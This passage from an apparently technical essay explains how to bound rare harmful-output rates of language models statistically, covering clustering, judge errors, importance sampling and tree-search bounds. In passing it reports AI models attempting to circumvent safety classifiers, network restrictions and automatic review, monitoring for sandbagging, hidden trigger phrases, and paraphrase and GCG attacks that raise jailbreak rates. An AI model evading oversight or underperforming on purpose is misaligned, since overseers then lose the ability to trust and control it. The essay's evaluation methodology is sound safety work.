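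This works well if dozens of templates have failures. If none do, every resample has a failure rate of zero, so the upper bound is also zero. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that a zero-width interval from identical clusters is not evidence of zero uncertainty. The bound is still too low with a single failure. For one failure in 10,200 prompts, the bootstrap gives an upper bound of about 0.03%, while the exact bound is 0.05% even if all the prompts are independent.

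GYROval cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for standard errors that correct for clustering, which tend to be too small with fewer clusters. For rare harms, 50 templates are not enough, because the relevant count is the number of templates with failures.

### Estimating ρ with almost no failures

A clean test says nothing about ρ. There is no variance between clusters or within them, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

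The tester can estimate ρ from other data, as Miller suggests for the variances in a planned evaluation. An older model or a harder set of prompts will produce more failures. For each failure, the tester can run the other variants of the same template and calculate the share that also fail. For a rare harm, this share is close to ρ. But the new model may have a different ρ from the old one. Safety training might remove failures that affect a whole template and leave scattered ones, or it might do the reverse. It is therefore sensible to choose a value near the top of the plausible range before the test.

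Pooling unlike prompts can also distort the estimate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) computes the design effect separately for items with correct and incorrect answers, because in a pooled estimate the difference between the two groups is counted as correlation within items. A tester who pooled plain requests with jailbreaks could overestimate ρ in the same way.

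A tester who doesn't trust any estimate of ρ can count each template as one trial and call it a failure if any of its variants fails. The failure rate per prompt can't be higher than the failure rate per template, so 2,995 templates with no failures support the 0.1% limit whatever ρ is. Testing only one of each template's 25 variants would give the same guarantee. The templates still have to be independent draws from the population that the certificate covers, which is doubtful if one team wrote them all from the same list of known jailbreaks.

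### New prompts or more responses

For a claim about the rate per response, new prompts are better than repeats whenever they cost the same. Repeats can pay if prompts are expensive to write. If a new prompt costs a, and generating and judging one response costs b, the design effect implies that the cheapest number of responses per prompt is

m = √( (a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response and responses to the same prompt have ρ = 0.3, the formula gives 4.8 responses per prompt.

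| Responses per prompt | Prompts needed | Responses needed | Total cost, in units of one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 32,945 |
| 5 | 1,318 | 6,590 | 19,770 |
| 25 | 983 | 24,575 | 34,405 |

Collecting five responses per prompt cut the cost by 40% compared with collecting one, but collecting 25 cost more than collecting one. Miller's general explanation is that repeated answers average out the randomness in the model's sampling, but not the differences between questions. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

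Other claims need different designs. To bound the query risk of one known prompt, the tester should draw every response from that prompt. If the certificate covers only new variants of the 120 templates tested, not templates in general, a clean test with 25 variants of each needs no correction for clustering.

A developer might also want to show that at most 0.1% of prompts have a query risk above 1%. That would require 3,151 prompts with 299 responses to each, or about 940,000 responses, all harmless. With one response per prompt, about 300,000 responses would be enough, but each would need a different prompt. Few developers have that many independent prompts, so repeated responses are probably the practical choice for this claim.

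### The Claude 2 model card

In the Claude 2 case described earlier, Anthropic's testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four of the prompts. Kaur calculates a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts flagged. If the 328 prompts are independent, the clustering of responses within a prompt does not invalidate this interval, because each prompt counts once.

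Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate such an interval for the rate per response, because the card omits the number of harmful responses. According to Kaur, the card reports that about half of the sampled responses failed in one flagged case. If two or three out of five failed, then, given one failure, another response to that prompt would fail 25% to 50% of the time. This suggests a ρ in that range and a design effect of 2 to 3, which would make the 1,640 responses worth roughly 550 to 820 independent ones. One prompt is very weak evidence for ρ, but the card provides no other.

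The public announcement was even vaguer. In it, Anthropic wrote that Claude 2 was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal red-teaming evaluation. A reader can't tell from this whether the rate of harmful responses fell from 2% to 1% or from 20% to 10%.

### Counts in developers' disclosures

Kaur also reviewed nine documents, published between 2023 and May 2025, in which developers describe their frontier models. Only one result in them gave an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate, and none of the results came with the information on clustering needed to interpret them. Kaur calls the review preliminary and doesn't name the one result, though the Claude 2 figure fits the description.

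Developers have since published more error margins and larger tests, but they still tend to leave the counts out of their headline claims. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of violating requests, with a margin of ±0.29%. That margin corresponds to about 5,600 independent responses if it is a 95% interval, or about 1,460 if it is one standard error.

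In the summary of its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, together with rarer attempts at illegitimate access, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An upper confidence bound of 0.01% would require about 30,000 independent completions even if none contained such an attempt, and the summary does not give the number monitored. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that monitoring found no instances of several behaviours, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). The upper bound this result supports depends on how many completions were monitored.

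In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI says that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from users and red-teamers. This comparison does not bound either model's rate of harmful output. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, which is correct and welcome.

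According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an account of the card by the analyst firm Futurum Group, OpenAI simulated deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and saw no attempts by Astra to circumvent an automatic review, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all 54,000 tasks were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of attempts would be about 0.006%. If they came in groups of 100, each from a single project, with ρ = 0.1, the design effect would be 10.9 and the same result would give a bound of about 0.06%.

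These are long documents, and counts elsewhere in them could fill some of the gaps. But a reader needs the counts next to the claim. A developer who publishes a harmful-output rate should state:

1. what counts as one trial, with an adaptive attack counted once however many messages it contains, as in Cortex;
2. the number of templates, prompts and responses, and how the tester chose the templates;
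3. the number of harmful responses, and the number of prompts and templates that produced at least one;
4. the value of ρ, where it came from, and the method used to compute the bound;
5. how many prompts drew no harmful responses, how many drew one, and so on up to the number sampled.

With the last item, anyone can compute the rate per prompt, the rate per response and an estimate of ρ for repeated responses. Reporting that item for Claude 2 would have taken six numbers.

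## Allowing for mistakes by the judge

The bounds so far assume that the judge labels every response correctly. When there are thousands of responses to label, the judge is usually a language model or a trained classifier, which misses some harmful responses and flags some harmless ones. Misses make the deployed model look safer than it is, and false flags make it look less safe. A tester who knows how often the judge makes each mistake can correct for both, but when the limit is 0.1%, the tester usually can't know the rate of false flags precisely enough.

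### Sensitivity, false positives and the Rogan-Gladen estimator

A judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If the true harmful-output rate is p, the judge flags a share

r = s p + f (1 − p)

of all responses. Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and medical researchers use it to correct the results of imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model judges.

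Suppose the judge in the running example catches 80% of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one. A model at the 0.1% limit then has an observed rate of 0.08%, so the upper bound on the observed rate must be 0.08% or lower. That takes 3,744 clean trials, a quarter more than the 2,995 needed with a perfect judge.

False positives are a much bigger problem than false negatives. If the judge flags 0.5% of harmless responses, a model that never produces harmful output will still receive about 15 flags in 2,995 trials, and its chance of receiving none is about three in ten million.

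The tester could try to subtract the false flags with the formula. With s = 80% and f = 0.5%, the judge flags 0.50% of responses from a perfectly harmless model and 0.58% from a model at the limit. Distinguishing these two rates, with an 80% chance of passing the harmless model, takes about 54,000 trials. The tester also needs an almost exact value of f. If f is actually 0.42% but the tester believes it is 0.50%, the formula gives an estimated harm rate of about zero for a model exactly at the limit.

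It takes far less work to have people review every flagged response, about 15 in this example, and count only those they confirm as harmful. The false-positive rate of the combined procedure is then close to zero, so the tester only has to correct for misses. Misses include harmful responses that the reviewers wrongly clear, so s should describe the judge and the reviewers together.

### Estimating the sensitivity

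The figure of 80% would normally be estimated from a sample of responses that people have already labelled as harmful. If the judge flags 80 out of 100, its true sensitivity could be well below 80%. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower bound of 70.8% at 97.5% confidence.

The tester can account for both this uncertainty and the test's own by splitting δ, as with several candidate models. With δ at 5%, the tester allows a 2.5% chance of error in the claim that the sensitivity is at least L, and another 2.5% in the claim that the rate of confirmed flags is at most U. Both claims hold at least 95% of the time, and when they do, the harmful-output rate is at most U/L.

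| Labelled harmful responses | Flagged by the judge | Lower bound on sensitivity | Clean trials for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 56% | about 6,550 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% | about 5,210 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% | about 4,770 |

An uneven split can reduce the number of trials needed. With 100 labelled responses, allotting 1% to the sensitivity and 4% to the trials reduces it from 5,210 to about 4,660. The tester has to choose the split before seeing any results.

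The corrections also multiply. If the prompts come from templates with 25 variants each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, which raises the required number of trials from 5,210 to roughly 17,700.

Without some human labels, no number of clean trials is enough. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer transactions handled by AI agents, points out that when a judge flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is useless and the true rate could be anything. The study's judge detected only about a fifth of the known types of failure. If a harm judge had a sensitivity of exactly 20%, the running example would need 14,978 clean trials.

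### Measured error rates of harm judges

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much judges differ on identical responses. They tried 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, with two attacks on each of two Llama models, which gave 2,080 responses. Eight judges, all of types used in published red-teaming papers, labelled every response. One of the attacks, GCG, adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 GCG responses, 48 as harmful and 992 as harmless. The sensitivities and false-positive rates below are calculated from the published counts.

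| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Sensitivity | Harmless responses flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 85% | 27 | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 94% | 20 | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 56% | 6 | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 27% | 45 | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 16 | 67% | 16 | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 10 | 79% | 12 | 1.2% |
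| GPT-4o, scale, stated criteria | 7 | 85% | 24 | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 9 | 81% | 8 | 0.8% |

Even the lowest false-positive rate is six times the limit in the running example, so none of these judges could be used to verify that limit without human review. The sensitivity estimates are rough because they come from only 48 responses and one annotator. Llama Guard's estimated sensitivity of 94%, for instance, has a lower bound of 83% at 97.5% confidence.

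The judges agreed unanimously on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but the 112 on which they split included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. The high overall agreement mostly reflects how easy it is to recognise a refusal.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two existing sets of human-labelled responses. The best was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first set and 3.9% in the second. The second set leaves out refusals, so its harmless responses are harder to judge than most. Based on Mu's figures, JADES caught about 92% of the successful attacks in that set.

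### Sensitivity on the failures that remain

As with ρ, testers usually have to measure sensitivity on responses from an older model or a benchmark, where many of the harms are obvious. Safety training removes obvious failures more easily than subtle ones, so the judge may miss a much larger share of the failures that remain.

Suppose that a judge catches 95% of obviously harmful responses and 30% of subtly harmful ones. Before safety training, 9% of a model's responses are obviously harmful and 1% are subtly harmful, so the judge's sensitivity is 88.5%. Training reduces these rates to 0.02% and 0.08%. The model is now exactly at the 0.1% limit, and the judge's sensitivity has fallen to 43%. A tester who still assumed 88.5% would require 3,384 clean trials, and the model would pass 23% of the time instead of 5%.

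The results of Wan and colleagues show a shift of this kind between two models. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 harmful responses from Llama-2 (77%), but only 10 of the 26 from Llama-3 (38%). Most of the Llama-3 responses it missed answered requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of the responses could also raise a safety judge's miss rate, by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. If that lowered sensitivity from 80% to 56%, a model at the limit would pass the 3,744-trial test 12% of the time.

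Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is truly good or bad, which would let a tester measure sensitivity once and reuse it for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption by having judges mark exam answers as correct or incorrect. For one judge, s − f on biology questions was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. Reusing one model's error rates for the other can reverse which model appears better, and the bias grows in proportion to 1/(s − f). The judges were not assessing harm, but I see no reason to expect harm to be easier to judge consistently than biology.

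### Judges that resemble the cost model

The judge's misses are most dangerous when they match those of the cost model used in training. Suppose that 2% of a language model's responses are harmful, the cost model misses a fifth of these, and training removes every response the cost model catches. The language model will then produce harmful output 0.4% of the time, which is four times the limit. If the developer also uses the cost model as the judge, it will flag none of the remaining failures, and the language model will pass a test of any size. A judge whose misses were unrelated to the cost model's would still catch 80% of these failures, and the language model would almost certainly fail.

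Real judges fall between these cases, because developers often build judges and cost models from similar language models and similar labelled data. There is evidence that optimising against a judge produces responses that it misclassifies, but this evidence concerns false positives. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the printed counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper prints the percentages the other way round). False positives were especially common for attacks that generate many responses and keep the one that a judge rates most harmful. Over-optimisation against a cost model should produce misses instead, but the study can't show how many, because nobody labelled the responses that the judge had passed.

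A developer should therefore not use the judge in training or to choose between checkpoints. The developer should also estimate the judge's sensitivity on harmful responses that the cost model scored as safe, because those are the most likely to remain after training.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach uses people's labels to correct the judge's average directly, without estimating s and f. The tester has people label a small random sample of the candidate's responses, and runs the judge on both that sample and a much larger one. In the version called PPI++, which Fiedler gives in a simple form, the estimate is

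human rate in the small sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the small sample).

This λ is a weight, unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. If the judge flags a larger share of responses in the large sample than in the small one, the small sample probably contained unusually few harmful responses, and the correction raises the estimate. The tester chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the judge is useless, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that the required number of human labels is then the same as it would be without a judge.

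With a very large machine-labelled sample, the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − c², where c is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. For a judge with s = 80% and f = 0.5%, the variance falls by 74% when 20% of responses are harmful, about the same reduction as from using nearly four times as many human labels. When 0.1% are harmful, it falls by only 11%, because most of the judge's flags are false.

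Published gains also come from settings with much higher rates of harmful output. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate p, s and f together, using the human labels to restrict s and f to plausible ranges. They report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all responses alike. When they fitted separate error rates according to how confident the judge was, the error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The improvement was largest when there were few human labels. But the method accepts some bias in return for lower variance, which is reasonable when estimating a rate but risky when certifying an upper bound.

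*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for certification. The method uses the first formula in this section to convert the limit on p into a limit on the judge's observed rate, then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in r, s and f. The main simulation had a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Methods based on prediction-powered inference typically rejected fewer good models than this method did.

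According to the abstract, the method controls false passes in finite samples, but the theorem allows the false-pass rate to exceed its target by an amount that shrinks only as the samples grow, including the sample of known harmful responses. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 100 responses contains no harmful ones about 90% of the time, and the tester then has no estimate of s. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds instead.

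Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge is better than having people label a random sample. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad responses, and p is 0.1%, it has to be at least 99.9% accurate. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, even though the rates there are far from zero.

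If testers add harmful responses to the small sample so that it contains enough of them, prediction-powered inference will be biased unless they reweight the sample, because the method assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both samples. The Rogan-Gladen estimator doesn't have this problem, but it requires s and f to be the same in both.

### Auditing unflagged responses

Human review of flagged responses does not reveal harmful responses that the judge passed. To find those, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged responses.

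*Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes such an audit. The researchers attacked a small Qwen model with up to 10,000 altered versions of each prompt and ran two judges on the responses. People then checked 96 responses that both judges had passed and found 3 harmful ones, a rate of 3% with an interval from under 1% to about 9%. The paper reports that one judge, Granite, caught 85% of the harmful responses and the other, the HarmBench classifier, caught 30%, but these percentages count only harmful responses that at least one judge flagged. There were about 29,000 of those, by the paper's figures. At the 3% rate, a million passed responses would contain another 31,000 harmful ones, and including them would lower Granite's sensitivity to about 41%.

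When the limit is 0.1%, replacing the sensitivity estimate with an audit takes about as much human labeling as using no automated judge. If the judge flags 0.5% of responses and reviewers clear them all, the tester still has to show that the rate of harmful output among the other 99.5% is at most about 0.1%. To show this, people must check nearly 3,000 of those responses and find none harmful. So at this limit the judge saves human work only if the tester accepts a sensitivity measured on other responses.

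A smaller audit can still expose a very bad judge. If 300 sampled unflagged responses are all harmless, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unflagged responses are harmful. But an audit of that size would have only about a 16% chance of finding even one miss by the judge in the earlier example, whose sensitivity had fallen to 43%.

Auditors can sample more heavily from responses for which the judge's confidence was low. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, for audits of model accuracy, that a badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful for dividing responses into groups. The estimate is valid if the auditors sample at random within each group and weight the groups by size.

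The large group that looks safe usually contributes most of the uncertainty in the estimate. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) found this when checking for faulty questions in a benchmark for writing database queries. The researchers checked all 73 flagged questions, 40 of the 130 that an earlier review had cleared, and 40 of the 305 that had never raised suspicion. They estimated that 17.5% of the questions were faulty, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The 305 unsuspected questions contributed three quarters of the variance.

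Audits can also find too few harmful cases. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), people reviewed flagged and unflagged records of AI agents at work, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark. They struggled to find the 100 confirmed violations they wanted, and their sensitivity estimates had wide intervals.

### Judge errors and different definitions of harm

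All of these corrections assume that there is a right answer, which the judge may miss. But when two judges disagree, they may be applying different definitions of harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on comparing attack success rates, distinguishes the criterion a tester intends to apply from the judge the tester uses. The judge's departures from that criterion are errors that s and f can describe, whereas using a different criterion changes p itself.

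Wan and colleagues found both plain errors and apparent errors that may reflect the judge's definition of harm. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 harmless responses from Llama-3, of which 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It also missed 35 harmful responses. However, 23 of these answered requests for misinformation, which is not one of its categories, so by its own definition it may not have been wrong about them.

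In another case, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Having more judges vote on this story would not settle whether parody counts as harm. Repeating or combining judgments only helps with random errors, such as when a judge gives different verdicts on the same response. It doesn't help when all the judges miss the same kind of harm.

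The cut-off score is also part of the definition of harm. One GPT-4o judge rated responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. Published papers use both cut-offs. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

Human reviewers also disagree. Three annotators labelled one of the datasets that Mu used, and their agreement was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is good by the usual standards, but it leaves room for disputes, and in a test that allows no failures, one disputed response decides the result. With 3,744 trials and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, reviewers would have to check about 19 wrongly flagged responses, knowing that confirming any of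 them as harmful would make the model fail the test. Before the test, the tester should therefore write down how to treat borderline cases. The flagged responses should go to reviewers who don't work for the developer, mixed with other responses so that the reviewers can't tell which were flagged.

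## Bounding rates too small to sample directly

Showing by direct sampling that a harmful-output rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no harmful output. At a rate of one in a million, the service in the running example, which gives 10 million responses a day, would still produce ten harmful responses a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure rare harm without waiting for it to occur. Some methods make harmful responses more common and correct for the change, some add up the probabilities of possible responses, and some extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test. These methods are good at showing that a model is riskier than it looks but much worse at showing that it is safe.

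The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues, described earlier, shows how much risk an ordinary test can miss. They tested models on 313 harmful requests, comparing one greedy response per request with 10,000 samples per request. With the larger number of samples, the share of requests that drew a harmful response rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. Repeated sampling also changed the ranking, since Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first but on more after 1,000 samples per request.

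The experiment sampled 3.13 million responses per model, but 10,000 samples of one prompt can't reliably detect a query risk (the chance that the prompt draws a harmful response) much below one in 10,000.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from an altered model that produces harm more often, then corrects for the alteration. For a fixed prompt x, let M(y) be the probability that the original model gives the response y, and A(y) the probability that the altered model gives it. From k responses drawn from the altered model, the estimate of the query risk is

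q̂(x) = (1/k) Σ [ M(yᵢ) / A(yᵢ) ] J(x, yᵢ).

Harmless responses add nothing to the sum, because J is 0 for them. A harmful response adds its weight, M/A, which is small if the altered model gives that response much more often than the original does. Anyone with access to the network's weights can compute the probabilities M and A, since each is a product of token probabilities. The expected value of the estimate equals the true query risk if the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

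Suppose the original model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 times, the altered model does so half the time, and all the weights are equal. Each weight is then 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 responses from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate has a standard error of 4.5% of its value. With 500 responses from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful responses. Direct sampling would take five million responses to match the 4.5% error.

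Real gains are much smaller, because the weights are far from equal and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. The ideal altered model would give only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the query risk, so one response would be enough to calculate it. Nobody can sample from that model, so Angell and colleagues look for the closest one they can build.

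They alter a model by shifting its internal activations so that it refuses less. Three settings control the result: the strength of the shift, the number of opening tokens the altered model writes before the original takes over, and the share of the original's probabilities mixed in at each token. A stronger shift produces harmful responses more often, but the responses resemble the original's less, and the weights become more uneven. The researchers choose the settings in three steps.

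1. Sample responses under many random settings, using 10% of the requests.
2. Weight each harmful response by how likely the original model is to give it, relative to the model that produced it.
3. Pick the settings that make these weighted responses most probable.

This is the cross-entropy method, a standard tool for rare events. It selects one altered model, which the researchers then use for every request.

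On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 responses by the altered model mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 responses by the original. Overall, Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a query risk of around one in 10,000. They also measured how often Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B flattered the user or made up facts in reply to innocent but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

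The comparison can't show how accurate the method is for much smaller risks. A request with a risk of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of drawing no harmful responses in 10,000 samples, and the researchers excluded requests that drew none. If it draws exactly one harmful response, the 95% interval for its risk runs from about 0.0003% to 0.056%, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. A request with a risk of one in 100,000 could enter the comparison only if direct sampling overestimated its risk at least tenfold.

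### Rewording the request

Because these estimates took less compute, the researchers could study how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 requests; it refused to paraphrase the remaining four. They then estimated the query risk of every version.

The risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. The table gives two of the requests that Angell and colleagues picked at random, each with the riskiest of its 25 paraphrases.

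| Model | Request A, original | Request A, riskiest paraphrase | Request B, original | Request B, riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.15% | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% | 0.02% | 45% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, rewording request B raised the estimated risk by a factor of about two million. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, so the researchers checked them by direct sampling. They drew 100 responses from the original model to each of 100 requests and to each request's riskiest paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

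A certificate for one wording of a request gives almost no assurance against a user who can rephrase it. The paraphrases were not jailbreaks, and a user who got a refusal could easily type something similar.

### An accurate estimate need not be an upper bound

Importance sampling can badly underestimate a risk. Suppose that, on one prompt, the original model gives an openly harmful answer once in 100,000 times and a harmful answer disguised as a story once in 1,000. The altered model gives the open kind half the time and the disguised kind about once in a billion responses. After 500 responses, the tester will almost certainly estimate the risk at about one in 100,000, with a small standard error, even though the true risk is 101 times as high.

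The estimate is still right on average, because a story would carry a weight of a million if one appeared. But the chance that a sample of 500 responses contains a story is about one in two million. Nearly every run therefore gives an estimate that is too low, and the tester can't tell this from the sample.

Drawing a share α of whole responses from the original model, and the rest from the altered one, limits the damage. No weight can then exceed 1/α. However, a kind of harm that the altered model never produces can turn up only in the original's share. If the original produces it with probability ε, each draw has a chance αε of showing it, and ruling it out at 95% confidence takes about

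3/(αε)

draws. Direct sampling takes about 3/ε. With α = 10% and ε = 0.1%, the mixture needs about 30,000 responses, compared with 3,000 from the original model alone. So a tester who makes no assumption about which harms the altered model can produce will never need fewer samples than direct sampling does.

Angell and colleagues mix the two models at each token instead, which makes the limit on the weights much looser. For a 100-token response, a weight can be as high as 1/α^100, or about 10^30 with α = 50%. If the altered model wrote only the first ten tokens, the limit would fall to about 1,000, because tokens from the original model don't affect the weight.

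Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower confidence bound on the true query risk, as long as the tester fixed the altered model beforehand. The estimate is never negative and its average over repeated runs is the true risk, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times that risk in at most 5% of runs. For Llama-3.1-8B and the riskiest paraphrase of request B, the bound is 1.4% if we ignore that the researchers picked the paraphrase for its high estimate. No matching rule gives an upper bound, so Qwen's estimated risk of zero on request A is not evidence that the model would never respond harmfully to it.

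The judge's false positives also matter more at these rates, because they could easily account for all of an estimated query risk of one in ten million. People would have to review the flagged responses, and a sample from the altered model contains many of them.

### Harms that no search can find

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already tried importance sampling on prompts instead of responses. They fed random strings of tokens to very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely next one. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

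Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the target token and reweighted them. Two others, called activation extrapolation, did not need to find such inputs. The better of these two recorded the model's final internal activations on random inputs and split each into two uncorrelated parts. Treating the parts as independent, it combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the target token.

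Importance sampling was the most accurate method overall, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where it must fail. In their example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a code that nobody can work backwards from. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would return zero. Yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

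A language model with a hidden trigger phrase would pose a similar problem for red teams. Activation extrapolation might help because it doesn't depend on finding the phrase. But it assumes independence instead, and the estimate can be too low if that assumption is wrong. The experiments also covered only single tokens at temperature zero, a much simpler task than judging whole responses.

### Lower bounds from the tree of responses

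A tester with access to the weights can also calculate the probability of a response without sampling it. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree whose root is the empty response and whose branches each add a token. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful responses would give the exact query risk, but the tree is far too large to search in full.

Searching only some of the possible responses still gives a lower bound on the query risk. If the harmful responses found so far have a total probability of one in a million, the query risk is at least one in a million. This bound is certain, with no confidence level attached, and it can only rise as the search continues.

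Nazeri and colleagues use this to bound very small risks. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the most promising unfinished response, extends it with each of its most likely next tokens in turn, and runs the judge on the results. It ranks responses higher if they are probable and their activations resemble those of known harmful answers. This ranking may be poor, but that affects only how fast the bound rises.

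Once the judge flags an unfinished response, the algorithm counts every possible continuation as harmful. The method therefore works only for harm that later text can't undo. Using a forbidden word meets this condition, as does disclosing a password. Harm judged by overall meaning often doesn't, because a response may open with a dangerous claim and then refute it. In such cases, the "lower bound" could be higher than the true risk.

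The experiments gave the tree search and direct sampling the same budget of about 1,000 tokens. For one prompt about a dangerous substance, with Phi-4 sampling at temperature 1.0 from the ten most likely tokens at each step, the search gave a lower bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the risk. Direct sampling gave a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 26%, because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about a dozen responses. For a similar prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, the lower bound was 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper bound was 5.2%. The true risk could be anywhere in a range of thirteen orders of magnitude for Phi-4 and five for Llama-3.2-3B.

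Nazeri and colleagues found harmful samples that put a lower bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the model's risk. This bound is compatible with any limit a regulator would plausibly set, including one in a billion. They write that the samples show the model cannot be certified as safe, but that is true only if "safe" means a risk of exactly zero. Developers can still use the samples to train the model not to produce them.

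### Upper bounds from the tree

An upper bound on harm must treat every response the search has not reached as possibly harmful. Suppose a search has found harmless responses with a total probability of 90% and harmful ones with a total probability of one in a million. The rest could be entirely harmless or entirely harmful, so the query risk is between one in a million and 10%. Finding one more harmful response raises the lower bound, but lowering the upper bound to 0.1% requires finding harmless responses with a total probability of at least 99.9%.

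*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both bounds. It starts from the empty response with no information about the query risk, so the initial bounds are 0 and 1. It then repeats the following steps.

1. Pick the most probable response, finished or unfinished, that it has not yet dealt with.
2. If the response is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add all the extended responses to the list.
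3. If it is finished, ask the judge, and add its probability to the harmless total or the harmful total.
4. Report the harmful total as the lower bound on the query risk, and 1 minus the harmless total as the upper bound.

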